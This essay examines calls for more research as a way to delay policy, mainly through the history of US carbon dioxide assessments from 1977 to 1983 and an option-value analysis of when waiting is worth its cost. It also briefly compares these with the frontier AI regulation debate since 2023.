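# Calls for more research as a delaying move in climate and AI policy

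## What a call for more research asks for

A call for more research is an argument that a policy decision should wait because knowledge is incomplete. Governments and industries have often made this argument when scientists warned of a harm that was not yet certain. From the late 1970s to the federal research program of 2001 and 2002, US officials responded to warnings about carbon dioxide with more study. Since 2023, some companies, legislators and researchers have asked governments to delay binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI) until there is stronger evidence of risk. Defenders of waiting point out that early rules can be expensive and wrong. Critics respond that there is always more to study, so the delay could continue indefinitely.

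### Two claims

Every such call claims that something important remains unknown (the knowledge claim) and that action should therefore be put off (the waiting claim).

The knowledge claim is nearly always true, so it settles very little. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill made this point in a January 1965 lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine on how to tell whether something in the environment causes a disease. In a passage quoted by Rosner (2015), Hill said that all scientific work is incomplete and that later findings may overturn any of it. He denied that this gives anyone "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have", or to postpone the action that knowledge seems to demand.

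The claim that policy should wait for more research needs its own argument. Anyone making it has to say roughly how long the research will take, which results would change the decision, and how much damage will build up in the meantime. Uncertainty alone establishes none of this, and it is no better a reason to act at once than to wait.

Calls for more research also differ in how the research relates to action. Suppose a town suspects that a solvent has leaked into its wells. The council could order a year of tests while people go on drinking the water, which is research instead of action. It could order the same tests and hand out bottled water until the results come in, which is research alongside action. Or it could resolve to close any well in which the solvent passes a stated level, which makes research a condition for action. All three councils would truthfully say that they want more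 research, but only the first and the last are postponing action. Research as a condition is easy to weaken. If the council never states the level or sets a date for the tests, its promise to act doesn't commit it to anything, and in practice the town has research instead of action.

### Two ways to be wrong

The council can act on a false alarm and close clean wells, or miss a real harm and leave open wells that are poisoning people.

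Medicine and industry provide examples of both. The maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, withdrew it in 1983 amid lawsuits that blamed it for birth defects. Later studies did not support this claim, and pregnant women had lost a useful treatment. By contrast, *When will we have enough evidence to require improvements at the workplace?* describes how a scientific dispute over whether chrysotile, one type of asbestos, was safe delayed the ban on asbestos in the 1980s and 1990s.

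Guarding against one mistake tends to make the other more likely. A council that demands overwhelming proof will close few clean wells but leave more poisoned ones open. Its demand is an evidentiary standard, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a government takes a given action. Hill thought the standard should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence enough to replace a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace. Very strong evidence should be required before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home or give up smoking. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, thought this might be Hill's most important lesson, although they found the drug a poor example, partly because of what happened to Bendectin and partly because Hill had dismissed what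 the women might want. On their reading, a government should take a step that brings a net benefit on average even without statistical proof, and should require near-certainty only for steps that cost a great deal.

How likely a danger must be to justify a measure depends on what the measure costs and how much harm it would prevent. Let *C* be the cost of the measure, *H* the harm it would prevent if the danger is real, and *p* the probability that the danger is real. Acting is better than never acting when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. A measure that costs $1 million and would avert $20 million of harm is worth taking if the danger is more than 5% likely. If the same measure cost $15 million, the danger would have to be more than 75% likely. So the complaint that evidence is too weak means little until the speaker says which action it is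 too weak for. For example, evidence too weak to justify closing a power station may easily be strong enough to justify measuring its emissions.

People can agree on the evidence and still disagree about the standard, because different people often bear *C* and *H*. A company pays for the measure now, while the people the measure would protect may live elsewhere or in the future.

### Prudent waiting and obstruction

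A call for more research proposes deciding later, an option the arithmetic above leaves out. Sometimes that is the best choice. Prudent waiting means postponing action because what will be learned is worth more than the harm done in the meantime. For example, if a test due next week will show which of ten wells is contaminated, and a week's exposure does little damage, closing all ten today would be wasteful.

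Obstruction is postponement that blocks a justified decision, whether or not anyone intended it. Most research on climate politics defines it more narrowly. In *The First Portrait of Climate Obstruction across Europe*, Brulle and Roberts (2024) count only intentional efforts to slow or block policies that match the scientific consensus on what is needed to avoid dangerous interference with the climate. *Climate Obstruction*, the 2025 global assessment edited by Roberts, Milani and colleagues, also includes intent in its definition. This suits scholars who study lobbying campaigns and have documents showing what the campaigners knew. The narrower definition is harder to use where motives are hidden, and it depends on a consensus about what is necessary. There was no such consensus on carbon dioxide policy in the 1970s, and there is none on AI policy today.

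Obstruction by intent should be distinguished from obstruction by effect. In obstruction by intent, a company or government stresses doubt because it wants no decision. *Climate Obstruction in the UNFCCC* (2025), from the academic Climate Social Science Network, includes this practice among fourteen tactics seen in United Nations climate talks, describing delegates who claim that too little is known in order to weaken the basis for stronger action. Obstruction by effect is delay that nobody has to intend. In the asbestos dispute, for example, scientists can delay a ban simply by hesitating too long over how to interpret their results. De Pryck, Viola and colleagues, who study deliberate obstruction, call it an important cause of weak climate action but not the only one in *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2025).

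The wider definition puts honest, careful scientists in the same category as lobbyists, under a term that sounds like an accusation. "Justified" in this definition also has to mean justified on the evidence available at the time. A government that waited for good reasons did not obstruct anything, even if the outcome was bad, but one that blocked a well-founded measure did, even if the harm later turned out smaller than feared.

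### Carbon dioxide: the reports of 1977 and 1979

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs part of the heat that the Earth's surface radiates toward space, so adding more of it warms the lower atmosphere. This is called the greenhouse effect, although the National Research Council's *Energy and Climate* (1977) points out that the name is slightly inaccurate, because a greenhouse stays warm mainly by keeping its air from rising and mixing. Scientists express the strength of the effect as climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

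The oceanographer Roger Revelle chaired a 1977 panel of the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academy of Sciences. The panel first considered the heat, dust and gases produced by energy use and concluded that carbon dioxide had the greatest potential to disturb the global climate. If the world kept relying on fossil fuels, carbon dioxide concentrations might peak between 2150 and 2200 at four to eight times the preindustrial level, with warming of more than 6°C.

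Revelle's panel then answered the argument that, with so much uncertainty, it was wisest to do nothing yet. It said the effects of a century of fossil fuel use would take about a millennium to fade, so if governments waited until they felt the change, "the die will already have been cast". Replacing fossil fuels would also take decades.

The panel recommended a worldwide research program and new institutions to run it, but did not propose to cut emissions. On energy, the closest it came to action was to ask for further study of conservation measures and "their prompt implementation". In the National Research Council's foreword, Philip Abelson and Thomas Malone advised against both panic and complacency and asked for urgency in resolving the scientific questions. They added that if research validated the preliminary estimates, a reassessment of global energy policy must start promptly. This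 made action conditional on research, but they did not say what finding would count as validation, who would judge it, or by when.

President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, drew on the panel's work in a memo of 7 July 1977, which urged a policy "neither complacent nor panicky". *Between complacency and panic* (Henderson, 2020) describes this language as a way to buy time. Press and other officials doubted that the country could quickly cut its fossil fuel use, and they thought the next decade left room to build a scientific consensus that would justify a stronger response. A minority of scientists and advocates objected that waiting would make the problem harder to solve. Postponing a decision about carbon dioxide also did not hold emissions steady. The Carter administration was promoting coal and synthetic fuels to reduce dependence on foreign oil, according to *Government*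 (2026), the American Institute of Physics' history of Washington's dealings with climate science.

In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how solid the climate projections were. Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days that July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and wrote the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), known as the Charney report. They asked how much warming would follow if carbon dioxide doubled, leaving aside how much fuel the world would burn. The more realistic computer models gave between 2°C and 3.5°C. The group then looked for anything the models might have missed. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which adds to the warming. Changes in cloud could offset some of it, but the group found no process strong enough to make the warming negligible. Allowing for the models' flaws, it estimated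 the warming from a doubling, called the climate sensitivity, at about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The group also said that nobody could yet predict the regional changes that a farmer or a mayor would most want to know about.

Charney's group thought that the ocean might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades, and this finding bore most directly on waiting. The warming would still come, but a clear signal of it might appear only when a large change was already inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's Climate Research Board, drew the policy conclusion in the foreword, writing, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Later accounts, including the one by the American Institute of Physics, credit the sentence to Charney's panel. The difference matters a little, because the panel's task was to assess the knowledge claim,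 and Suomi answered the waiting claim.

Few in Washington took it up. When a scientist briefing an official on a 1979 global warming report said that trouble might start in fifty years, the official replied, "Get back to me in forty-nine." William Nierenberg, a member of Suomi's board, later led the Academy's next major study, the Nierenberg report of 1983.

In 1979, climate sensitivity looked like the most important missing number, but its standard range was still 1.5°C to 4.5°C decades later. Anyone waiting for a narrower estimate would have waited a long time. The Met Office's *Global warming unlikely to be small* describes a 2020 study that finally raised the lower end to 2.3°C or more. Research did settle other questions in those forty years, including whether the world was warming and why.

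### Frontier AI: the debate since 2023

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies train these models on very large amounts of text and other data, and a single model can then write software, answer scientific questions or carry out long tasks on a computer. Its developers do not program these abilities one by one and may discover some only by testing the finished model.

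Governments began to seriously consider rules for these models in 2023. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it released a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. That month, thousands of people, including well-known AI researchers, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the US government. In November, ministers from 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England, where they backed the scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report.

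Some AI harms come from misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons. Others are malfunctions, which range from bad medical advice to a system that its operators can no longer control. Still others, such as lost jobs or power concentrated in a few companies, would come from wide use of models that work as intended. The evidence for these harms is uneven. AI-assisted fraud already has victims, while a large-scale loss of control is a forecast based on laboratory tests and argument. The AI debate has no equivalent of climate sensitivity, a single agreed quantity that researchers can try to estimate more precisely, so people who call for more research on AI have to specify which harm they mean before anyone can judge the call.

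### Dates

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report |
| 1983 | Nierenberg report |
| 1988 | Founding of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| 1992 | United Nations climate convention |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol |
| 2001 | US Climate Change Research Initiative |
| 2002 | US Climate Change Science Program |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement |
| 2022 | Release of ChatGPT |
| 2023 | US executive order on AI; Bletchley Park summit |
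| 2024 | Entry into force of the EU AI Act; veto of California's AI safety bill SB 1047 |
| 2025 | First International AI Safety Report |
| 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report |

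## The 1983 Nierenberg report and its case for studying first

Congress ordered the Nierenberg report in a law meant to increase the use of coal. In July 1979 President Carter proposed an $88 billion plan to make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale. Some scientists objected because this fuel releases more carbon dioxide than the oil it replaces. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences that he hoped the country would try to understand the long-term consequences before spending very large sums on synthetic fuel. MacDonald was also asking for study first, but he wanted to delay the fuel program while it was done.

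Congress went ahead and passed the Energy Security Act, which Carter signed in June 1980. The act set up a Synthetic Fuels Corporation to encourage production of two million barrels a day by 1992. To satisfy Senator Abraham Ribicoff and others who worried about carbon dioxide, it also gave the Academy three years to study how burning this fuel would affect the atmosphere, the climate and society. The research would accompany a policy that would probably make the problem worse.

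### The Schelling letter

The Academy had already given a short answer. In the spring of 1980, Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist known for his work on bargaining and nuclear strategy, led its panel on the economic and social side of the question. The panel wrote in a letter that carbon dioxide would pose difficult and divisive policy questions for every nation, and that nobody yet knew enough to answer most of them. It added, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

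That sentence goes further than most calls for more research because it makes a testable prediction, that researchers will learn faster than the problem develops. It leaves out the time a government needs to act on what it has learned. Roger Revelle's 1977 panel had warned that replacing fossil fuels would take decades, and the Charney group had warned that the ocean could hide the warming for decades. Suppose a serious harm becomes unavoidable in sixty years, and changing the energy system takes forty. Researchers then have twenty years to find the answer. If they take thirty, they will have learned faster than the problem developed, but the new energy system will arrive ten years too late.

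Schelling's panel included Revelle, the ecologist George Woodwell, the climate modeler Joseph Smagorinsky and William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. Schelling and these four then joined the nine-member Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee, which carried out the study for Congress with Nierenberg as chair. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010), the fullest defense of the committee's work, draws on its minutes and letters. Nierenberg's son Nicolas, his daughter Victoria Tschinkel and her husband Walter wrote the paper.

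### The argument of 1983

The committee's report, the National Research Council's *Changing Climate*, came out in October 1983. It ran to nearly 500 pages, with separately written papers on emissions, climate, sea level, farming and other subjects, and a ninety-page synthesis on behalf of all the members. The members called for a larger research program but recommended no near-term change in energy policy, because they judged that what people could learn in the coming years would do more good than a lack of action would do harm, and that a program of action without a program for learning could be costly and ineffective (synthesis, p. 61).

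The committee did not number its premises, but its argument needs four:

1. Research will teach governments what they need to know before the problem becomes serious.
2. Serious harm is decades away.
3. Cutting fossil fuel use early would cost a great deal and achieve little unless other countries joined in.
4. People can adapt to much of the change that does come.

The first premise, that research will produce useful knowledge, makes this a case for prudent waiting. Without it, the other three would be reasons to do nothing, and there would be no particular reason to study the climate.

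Although the committee members favored studying the problem first, they wrote that they were "deeply concerned" about changes of the size they expected, and that people might get into trouble in ways they had barely imagined. In his preface, William Nierenberg wrote that some problems are too important to ignore "until the fog lifts", and that this was one of them.

### Premise one: learning is fast

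A burst of research prompted by interest in carbon dioxide gave the premise some support. When Smagorinsky's panel updated the Charney report for the National Research Council in 1982, it had new work to assess on the oceans, airborne particles and other gases that trap heat. It also had two studies that predicted far less warming than most scientists expected. The panel found both flawed and incomplete, but their authors read its draft and remained unconvinced.

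The research in that episode was useful, but it did not narrow the estimate of warming. The 1982 panel kept the Charney group's range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The 1977 panel had already warned, in its report for the National Research Council, that reliable estimates of future climate could well take decades.

A paper in *Changing Climate* offers a more exact way to ask what research could teach. The economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe built a simple model of the world economy and its energy use to project how much carbon dioxide would accumulate. They picked ten uncertain quantities, such as population growth and the cost of extracting fossil fuels, and gave each a low, medium and high value. They then sampled 1,000 of the 59,049 possible combinations. Nordhaus and Yohe also widened some of the ranges they had found in published studies, because experts tend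 to cluster around the prevailing view.

In *Future Paths of Energy and Carbon Dioxide Emissions*, Nordhaus and Yohe then measured how much each quantity contributed to the uncertainty about carbon dioxide levels in 2100. The largest contributor, which they set at 100, was how easily economies could replace fossil fuels with other kinds of energy. General productivity growth came second, at 76. The share of emitted carbon dioxide that stays in the air, which climate scientists had studied at length, scored 44, and population growth scored 22.

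These rankings weaken the first premise. Better oceanography would not help anyone predict how fast productivity would grow in the 2040s. It was easier to investigate how readily fossil fuels could be replaced, but largely by trying to replace some. Nordhaus and Yohe warned against setting research budgets directly from their ranking, because some uncertainties are much easier to reduce than others. They still thought that gathering information might be the best decision under great uncertainty, particularly when a policy could not be reversed. But a policymaker would need some idea of how large the uncertainty was before choosing to wait.

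Some things became clearer, though not always in ways that mattered to policy. Woodwell believed that cutting down forests was releasing perhaps as much as 4.7 billion tons of carbon a year. Other members thought his figure was too high and suspected that plants and soils were absorbing more carbon than they released. The committee settled on about 2 billion tons. Later measurements did not support Woodwell's estimate, and he eventually admitted his mistake. But the dispute was about where carbon came from and where it went, so resolving it did little to show whether the country should burn less coal.

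### Premise two: serious harm is distant

Nordhaus and Yohe also used their thousand runs to estimate when carbon dioxide would double, which they defined as reaching a concentration of 600 parts per million (ppm). Half the runs reached that level by 2065. The chance of reaching it was about one in four before 2050 and one in twenty before 2035. A quarter of the runs did not reach it until 2100 or later. Earlier studies had often assumed that fossil fuel use would keep growing at a steady rate, which put doubling at about 2035. Nordhaus and Yohe expected slower economic growth, and they expected people to switch to other energy as fossil fuels became more expensive.

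Other members also gave reasons to see the danger as distant. Revelle estimated that the sea would rise by about 70 centimeters over the next century, half or less of what earlier studies had forecast. A workshop he chaired concluded that the West Antarctic ice sheet was very unlikely to disappear in less than 200 years. Paul Waggoner, an agricultural scientist, expected little harm to American farming apart from a possible shortage of irrigation water. A group led by Gunter Weller concluded that temperature records did not yet confirm that the warming had begun.

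John Perry, the Academy staff member who served as the committee's executive secretary, had already objected to this premise. His reply to Schelling's sentence appeared in the journal *Climatic Change* in 1981. He argued that doubling was a convenient round figure for modelers and had no special physical meaning. If twice as much carbon dioxide would change the climate significantly, the smaller increase so far had probably begun to change it too. On this view, there was no safe period in which to learn, because the gradual change had already started.

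Weller's group could not distinguish a warming signal from the natural variation of the past century, but this does not refute Perry's point. A change can be under way before anyone can detect it, and the Charney group had explained why the ocean would make that likely. Perry's point is weaker as an argument about how much harm waiting would do, because a small change in 1981 could be real and still do little damage. Perry had shown only that there would be some damage, while the committee's case depended on the damage staying small for a few decades.

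Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, attacked the same premise on different grounds. He reviewed the draft report in 1983 and complained that the committee gave too little weight to the upper bounds of its own estimates. The calculation that gave 2065 as the date for atmospheric carbon dioxide to double also gave a one-in-four chance of doubling before 2050, which sounds much more worrying. A one-in-four danger justifies any measure that costs less than a quarter of the harm it would prevent.

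Nordhaus and Yohe agreed with Weinberg, at least on method. They wrote that planning only for the best guess limited one's options, and they had built their model so that policymakers could see the less likely outcomes. The National Research Council's 1977 panel had raised another worry, which their thousand runs did not capture. If the climate changes in steps, a slow warming could precede a sudden shift, and decades of mild change would give people a false sense of how much time they had.

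### Premise three: early action is costly, and useless alone

Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a ton from Ohio warms the planet as much as a ton from Siberia. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit, which may be too small to notice if other countries keep burning coal. This is a strong argument against acting alone, and Schelling's panel had it in mind when it called the policy questions divisive. But it supports waiting only if waiting makes an agreement easier. More research might convince reluctant governments, but it might also make an agreement harder by showing some countries that they stood to lose little from warming.

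The claim that early action would be expensive rested on less analysis than one might expect. At a meeting in March 1982, the committee members agreed that talk of cutting emissions was premature and that they should consider the options without estimating the cost of cuts. They had Nordhaus's model, which could estimate how high a carbon tax would have to be to change what people burned. The committee did recommend research on alternative fuels, and it suggested that controlling other greenhouse gases might be a more practical place to start than carbon dioxide.

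The premise gained unexpected support from *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, a report the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released two days before *Changing Climate* appeared. Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes, who wrote it, were far more alarmed than the Academy's committee. They forecast warming of 2°C by about 2040 and more than 5°C by 2100, with a sea-level rise of 48 to 380 centimeters. Yet they could find no practical policy that would slow the warming much. Even a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would reduce it only from about 5°C to 3.5°C, and they thought such a ban economically and politically impossible. They recommended more research on adapting to a warmer world and on narrowing the range of estimates for climate sensitivity.

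So an alarmed agency and a calm committee gave the government similar advice in the same week. Defenders of the committee can reasonably emphasize this, since it suggests that a lack of good options, more than complacency about the science, kept people in 1983 from recommending cuts. The word "only" is questionable, though. A reduction of 1.5°C is about as much as the world has warmed since the nineteenth century, and in the 2015 Paris Agreement governments agreed to try to limit total warming to 1.5°C. Seidel and Keyes treated the ban as a failure because it would not stop the warming. Someone who asked how much damage it would prevent might have judged it more favorably, even if they still found it too expensive.

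Weinberg thought the committee had passed over conservation and nuclear power, which he considered the only ways to seriously slow the growth of carbon dioxide within the next 75 years. He begged the committee to say so in a prominent paragraph. It did not, although several members, including Revelle and William Nierenberg, favored nuclear power themselves. Nierenberg and colleagues point out that Weinberg had built a career on nuclear energy and saw carbon dioxide as a way to revive it. That is a reason to check his figures, but it has no bearing on whether a report that rejects early action as costly should first compare the available actions.

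### Premise four: people can adapt

Schelling wrote the chapter on what climate change would mean for human welfare. He stressed how different the world might be in fifty or a hundred years, when people could have other technologies and worries. He considered which coasts could be protected from a rising sea and how people had moved in response to climate. Revelle's workshop on water supplies had similarly concluded that farmers who relied on rain could probably adapt if they had time, while those who relied on irrigation would find it harder.

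Weinberg read the whole report as advice to calm down, on the assumption that farmers and irrigation managers would cope through many small decisions. He raised two objections. First, people had often migrated when their climate worsened, but borders were easier to cross then, and he doubted that rich countries would admit large numbers of people from places that could no longer feed themselves. Second, he found it odd that the committee should urge more research if adaptation was inevitable.

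The point about migration is the stronger of the two. Past migrations that succeeded are weak evidence of how people will fare if they are not allowed to move. The committee's faith in adaptation also came mainly from studying the United States, a rich country with several climates, while the people most at risk were those with the least money to adapt.

In answer to the second objection, a city that expects to adapt still needs research to know how high to build its sea wall. But such research serves a decision to adapt, which the government has in effect already made, rather than helping it decide whether to cut emissions. A committee that says "study first" has to make clear which kind of research it means, because research on whether to cut emissions requires someone to keep that option open until the results arrive.

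### Did the chairman change the message?

In 2008 three historians, Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell, published *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss*, an account of why the report expressed so little alarm. They argued that by 1980 scientists were approaching a consensus in favor of limiting carbon dioxide, and that William Nierenberg, the committee's chairman, reframed his colleagues' findings to resist it. In their account, the committee's physical scientists described a serious problem and its economists described a manageable one. The synthesis followed the economists and adopted the most reassuring interpretation where the evidence was uncertain. The historians also suspected political motives. Nierenberg had served on President Reagan's transition team, and in 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that later opposed limits on emissions.

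Nierenberg and colleagues answered in the same journal two years later, with good replies to several of the specific charges. Verner Suomi of the Academy's Climate Research Board asked William Nierenberg to lead the work in October 1979, more than a year before Reagan won the presidency. Congress had asked for an assessment of economic and social effects, so it is unsurprising that the committee included economists. A staff member, Jesse Ausubel, wrote the synthesis, with some editing by the chairman.

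They also traced a disputed sentence about climate sensitivity to Weller's group, which had compared past temperatures with past carbon dioxide levels. The sentence, in the synthesis, put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide more probably in the lower part of the 1.5°C to 4.5°C range. The historians had said that the chairman inserted it without evidence. The sensitivity could be as high as 4.5°C if the air had contained about 300 ppm of carbon dioxide before industrialization. If it had contained much less, the same small warming would have followed a larger rise in carbon dioxide, so the sensitivity had to be below about 3°C. Another committee member put the early level at perhaps 265 ppm, which favored the lower figure.

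The historians' claim of an emerging consensus also looks too strong, at least on policy. In 1979 MacDonald had led a study of carbon dioxide by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, mostly on defense. The JASON report predicted that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 2°C to 3°C of warming, but it described far-reaching action as premature. MacDonald went further than the report when he opposed synthetic fuel subsidies.

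The chairman wrote in the preface that the members wholeheartedly endorsed the synthesis's general conclusions, with no major dissents. Perry, who had told Schelling's panel that the problem was already here, wrote to Oreskes in 2007 that he would never have let the report go forward over a member's explicit objection. He also did not recall bitter complaints about the chairman's softness on immediate action. Only two of the more than twenty reviews were seriously critical. Weinberg thought the draft too relaxed, and an anonymous reviewer thought it had missed a chance to correct extreme predictions in the press and in Congress.

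This evidence has limits. The family could not find the exact draft that went to the reviewers, or the committee's response to them, so nobody can tell how far the criticism changed the text. Perry was recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier, and he had been responsible for the report himself. The family was also defending a father and father-in-law. Still, the historians offered no record of a member disowning the synthesis, which they would need to support the charge that the chairman overrode his colleagues.

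A weaker version of the historians' case is more defensible. Nine people can endorse every sentence of a synthesis whose order and emphasis make readers less worried than some of the chapters would. Complaints from both sides don't show that the emphasis was right. This version also doesn't assume that the chairman schemed. If the advice to wait was a mistake, the whole committee made it, including Revelle and Woodwell. The premises behind that advice should be judged on their merits, whoever drafted them.

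### The White House and the research budget

The Reagan administration welcomed the Academy's report and used it to counter the EPA's, which officials dismissed as overblown. They had some scientific support. Smagorinsky accused the EPA of being determined to produce spectacular numbers, and Nierenberg and colleagues note that the Academy's projections proved much closer than the EPA's to those that scientists accepted in 2007. But the committee had advised doing more research while waiting, and the administration was much keener on waiting than on funding the research.

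Carter's science office provided an initial $250,000 for the Academy's study but never authorized the rest, and most of the committee's work stopped for most of a year. William Nierenberg and Perry lobbied for funds until the Reagan White House approved them in June 1981. By then, according to a 1981 report in the CO2 Newsletter, officials had cut the study's expected cost from between $730,000 and $1.25 million to $600,000.

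The administration also moved to cut the Energy Department's carbon dioxide program, the main federal effort on the subject. Frederick Koomanoff, who took over the program in 1981, told the CO2 Newsletter that he aimed to determine whether there was a carbon dioxide problem and to gather hard data for decision makers. The first aim was a step backward from the Charney report. In 1982 two subcommittees, one of them from the House Science and Technology Committee, held a joint hearing and called department officials to explain the 1983 budget request and the changes in the program's scope and direction. The members also heard about recent results, including, according to the opening statement, some of the first measurable evidence that rising carbon dioxide was affecting the environment.

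A government that cuts the research while citing the need for it makes the first premise less true. The committee should not be blamed for this, since it had asked for a vigorous and expanded research program. But nothing obliged officials who took its advice to wait to fund the research as well. Postponing the decision required no funding, while the research that justified the delay had to compete for money every year.

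### How fast the learning went

The prediction Schelling's panel made in 1980 can be tested against the record since then. Since 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has published a range for climate sensitivity in each of its main assessments. The table lists these ranges beside the yearly average carbon dioxide concentration at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which has the longest continuous record.

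| Year | Assessment | Warming from a doubling | Carbon dioxide (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 1.5°C to 4.5°C | 337 |
| 1983 | *Changing Climate* | 1.5°C to 4.5°C, lower part more probable | 343 |
| 1990 | IPCC, first | 1.5°C to 4.5°C | 354 |
| 1995 | IPCC, second | 1.5°C to 4.5°C | 361 |
| 2001 | IPCC, third | 1.5°C to 4.5°C | 371 |
| 2007 | IPCC, fourth | 2°C to 4.5°C | 384 |
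| 2013 | IPCC, fifth | 1.5°C to 4.5°C | 397 |
| 2021 | IPCC, sixth | 2.5°C to 4°C | 416 |

The estimated range for climate sensitivity was as wide in 2013 as in 1979. The IPCC raised the lower end in 2007 and put it back in 2013. It halved the width, from 3°C to 1.5°C, only in 2021, after the work that the Met Office reported in 2020. The comparison is slightly unfair to the later scientists, who attached firmer probabilities to their ranges than Charney's group could. Even so, narrowing the range took 42 years, during which atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by about 80 ppm, more than it had risen between the start of industrialization and 1979. By 2024 it had reached about 425 ppm.

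One reason for the slow progress is that scientists learn about sensitivity partly by watching the planet warm. The more the climate has changed, the more clearly the effect of carbon dioxide stands out from natural variation. Waiting for a better estimate therefore meant letting some of the harm happen first. In The Conversation's *When should we act to reduce our greenhouse gas emissions*, climate modelers calculated that even another ten or twenty years of observations would reduce the uncertainty only slightly.

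Although the range narrowed slowly, the best estimate was the same in 2021 as in 1979. Charney's group and the IPCC both gave 3°C, so a government that had planned for 3°C would have been using today's figure all along. The width of the range still mattered to anyone who, like Weinberg, worried about the upper end, because for most of that time scientists could not rule out 4.5°C. But that was a reason for more caution while waiting for a narrower range.

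Schelling's panel fared better on other questions, such as whether carbon dioxide was warming the planet. Weller's group could not confirm this in 1983, but in 1995 the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. Twelve years is quick for a question of that size, and the answer came well before the date by which the committee expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to double. If the United States had needed to know only whether the warming was real, it could have learned this and still had decades to change its energy system.

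The uncertainty that Nordhaus and Yohe ranked first, how easily economies can replace fossil fuels, has also shrunk. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became far cheaper than almost anyone expected in 1983. The committee deserves a little credit, since it recommended research on alternative fuels. But much of the fall in cost came after governments began to subsidize buyers, as manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply by producing it in large quantities.

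## When waiting for information is worth the cost

The Nierenberg committee judged that the benefits of learning more in the coming years would outweigh the harm of inaction, but it quantified neither. Economists already had a method for comparing the two. It can be used to work out what must be true for waiting to be the better choice, though not whether a danger is real.

### Information and open options

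The value of information is how much a decision can be expected to improve if the decision-maker learns something first. It depends on whether the information could change the decision, so a water test has no value to a council that will close the well whatever the result.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher brought the idea into environmental economics in 1974, as did Claude Henry. Their typical case was a piece of wild land that someone wants to develop. Because development cannot be undone, only an owner who waits can still choose between developing the land and keeping it wild.

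The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest forever is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. At even odds, an owner who commits now to preserving it forever can expect 190, the average of 320 and 60. An owner who waits to find out can expect 230, because they can clear the forest if the information isn't there and get 140 instead of 60. The difference of 40 is the option value.

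That 40 is the gain from learning for an owner who has already ruled out clearing the forest today. If clearing it today were worth 200, the owner would gain only 30 by waiting. Economists have called both figures "option value", and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows how they are related. A government considering postponing a policy needs the second figure, because it measures the gain from waiting over the best immediate action.

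Both figures depend on two conditions that Fisher (1997) spelled out in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The owner must learn something by waiting and remain free to act on it. A government fails the first condition if it postpones a decision without paying for research, and the second if it lets the harm become unavoidable in the meantime.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

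In the forest example, only clearing is irreversible, so preserving the forest is both the cautious choice and the one that keeps options open. Decisions about carbon dioxide are harder because, according to the OECD chapter, both acting and waiting have irreversible consequences. A country that replaces its coal plants early cannot get the money back if warming turns out to be mild, while a country that keeps burning coal adds carbon dioxide that will stay in the air for centuries.

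Money spent on emissions controls can't be recovered, and waiting keeps open the option of never spending it. But waiting also gradually closes the option of a cooler planet, which is an irreversible loss and a reason to act. People who defend a delay by saying that it keeps options open have usually noticed only the irreversible spending.

Some actions are easier to reverse than others, and acting early is less risky when a government can reverse what it has done. For example, a legislature can repeal a carbon tax within a year, but it can't undo the construction of a nuclear power station.

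### A worked example

Suppose a possible harm of 100 has a 20% chance of being real. The government can act now, at a cost of 15, and prevent all the harm. Or it can wait for research, which is free, and act only if the danger proves real. Acting later also costs 15 but prevents only a share *f* of the harm. The probability that the research settles the question in time is *q*.

Never acting costs 20 on average, so acting now is better. Whether acting now is also better than waiting depends on *f* and *q*.

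If research is certain to succeed, *q* is 1. Four times in five, the danger is imaginary and waiting costs nothing. Otherwise, the government pays 15 and also suffers the harm that late action can't prevent. The average cost of waiting is 0.2 × (15 + 100(1 − *f*)). If late action prevents 90% of the harm, waiting costs 5 and is by far the best choice. If it prevents 60%, waiting costs 11. At 40%, waiting costs 15, the same as acting now.

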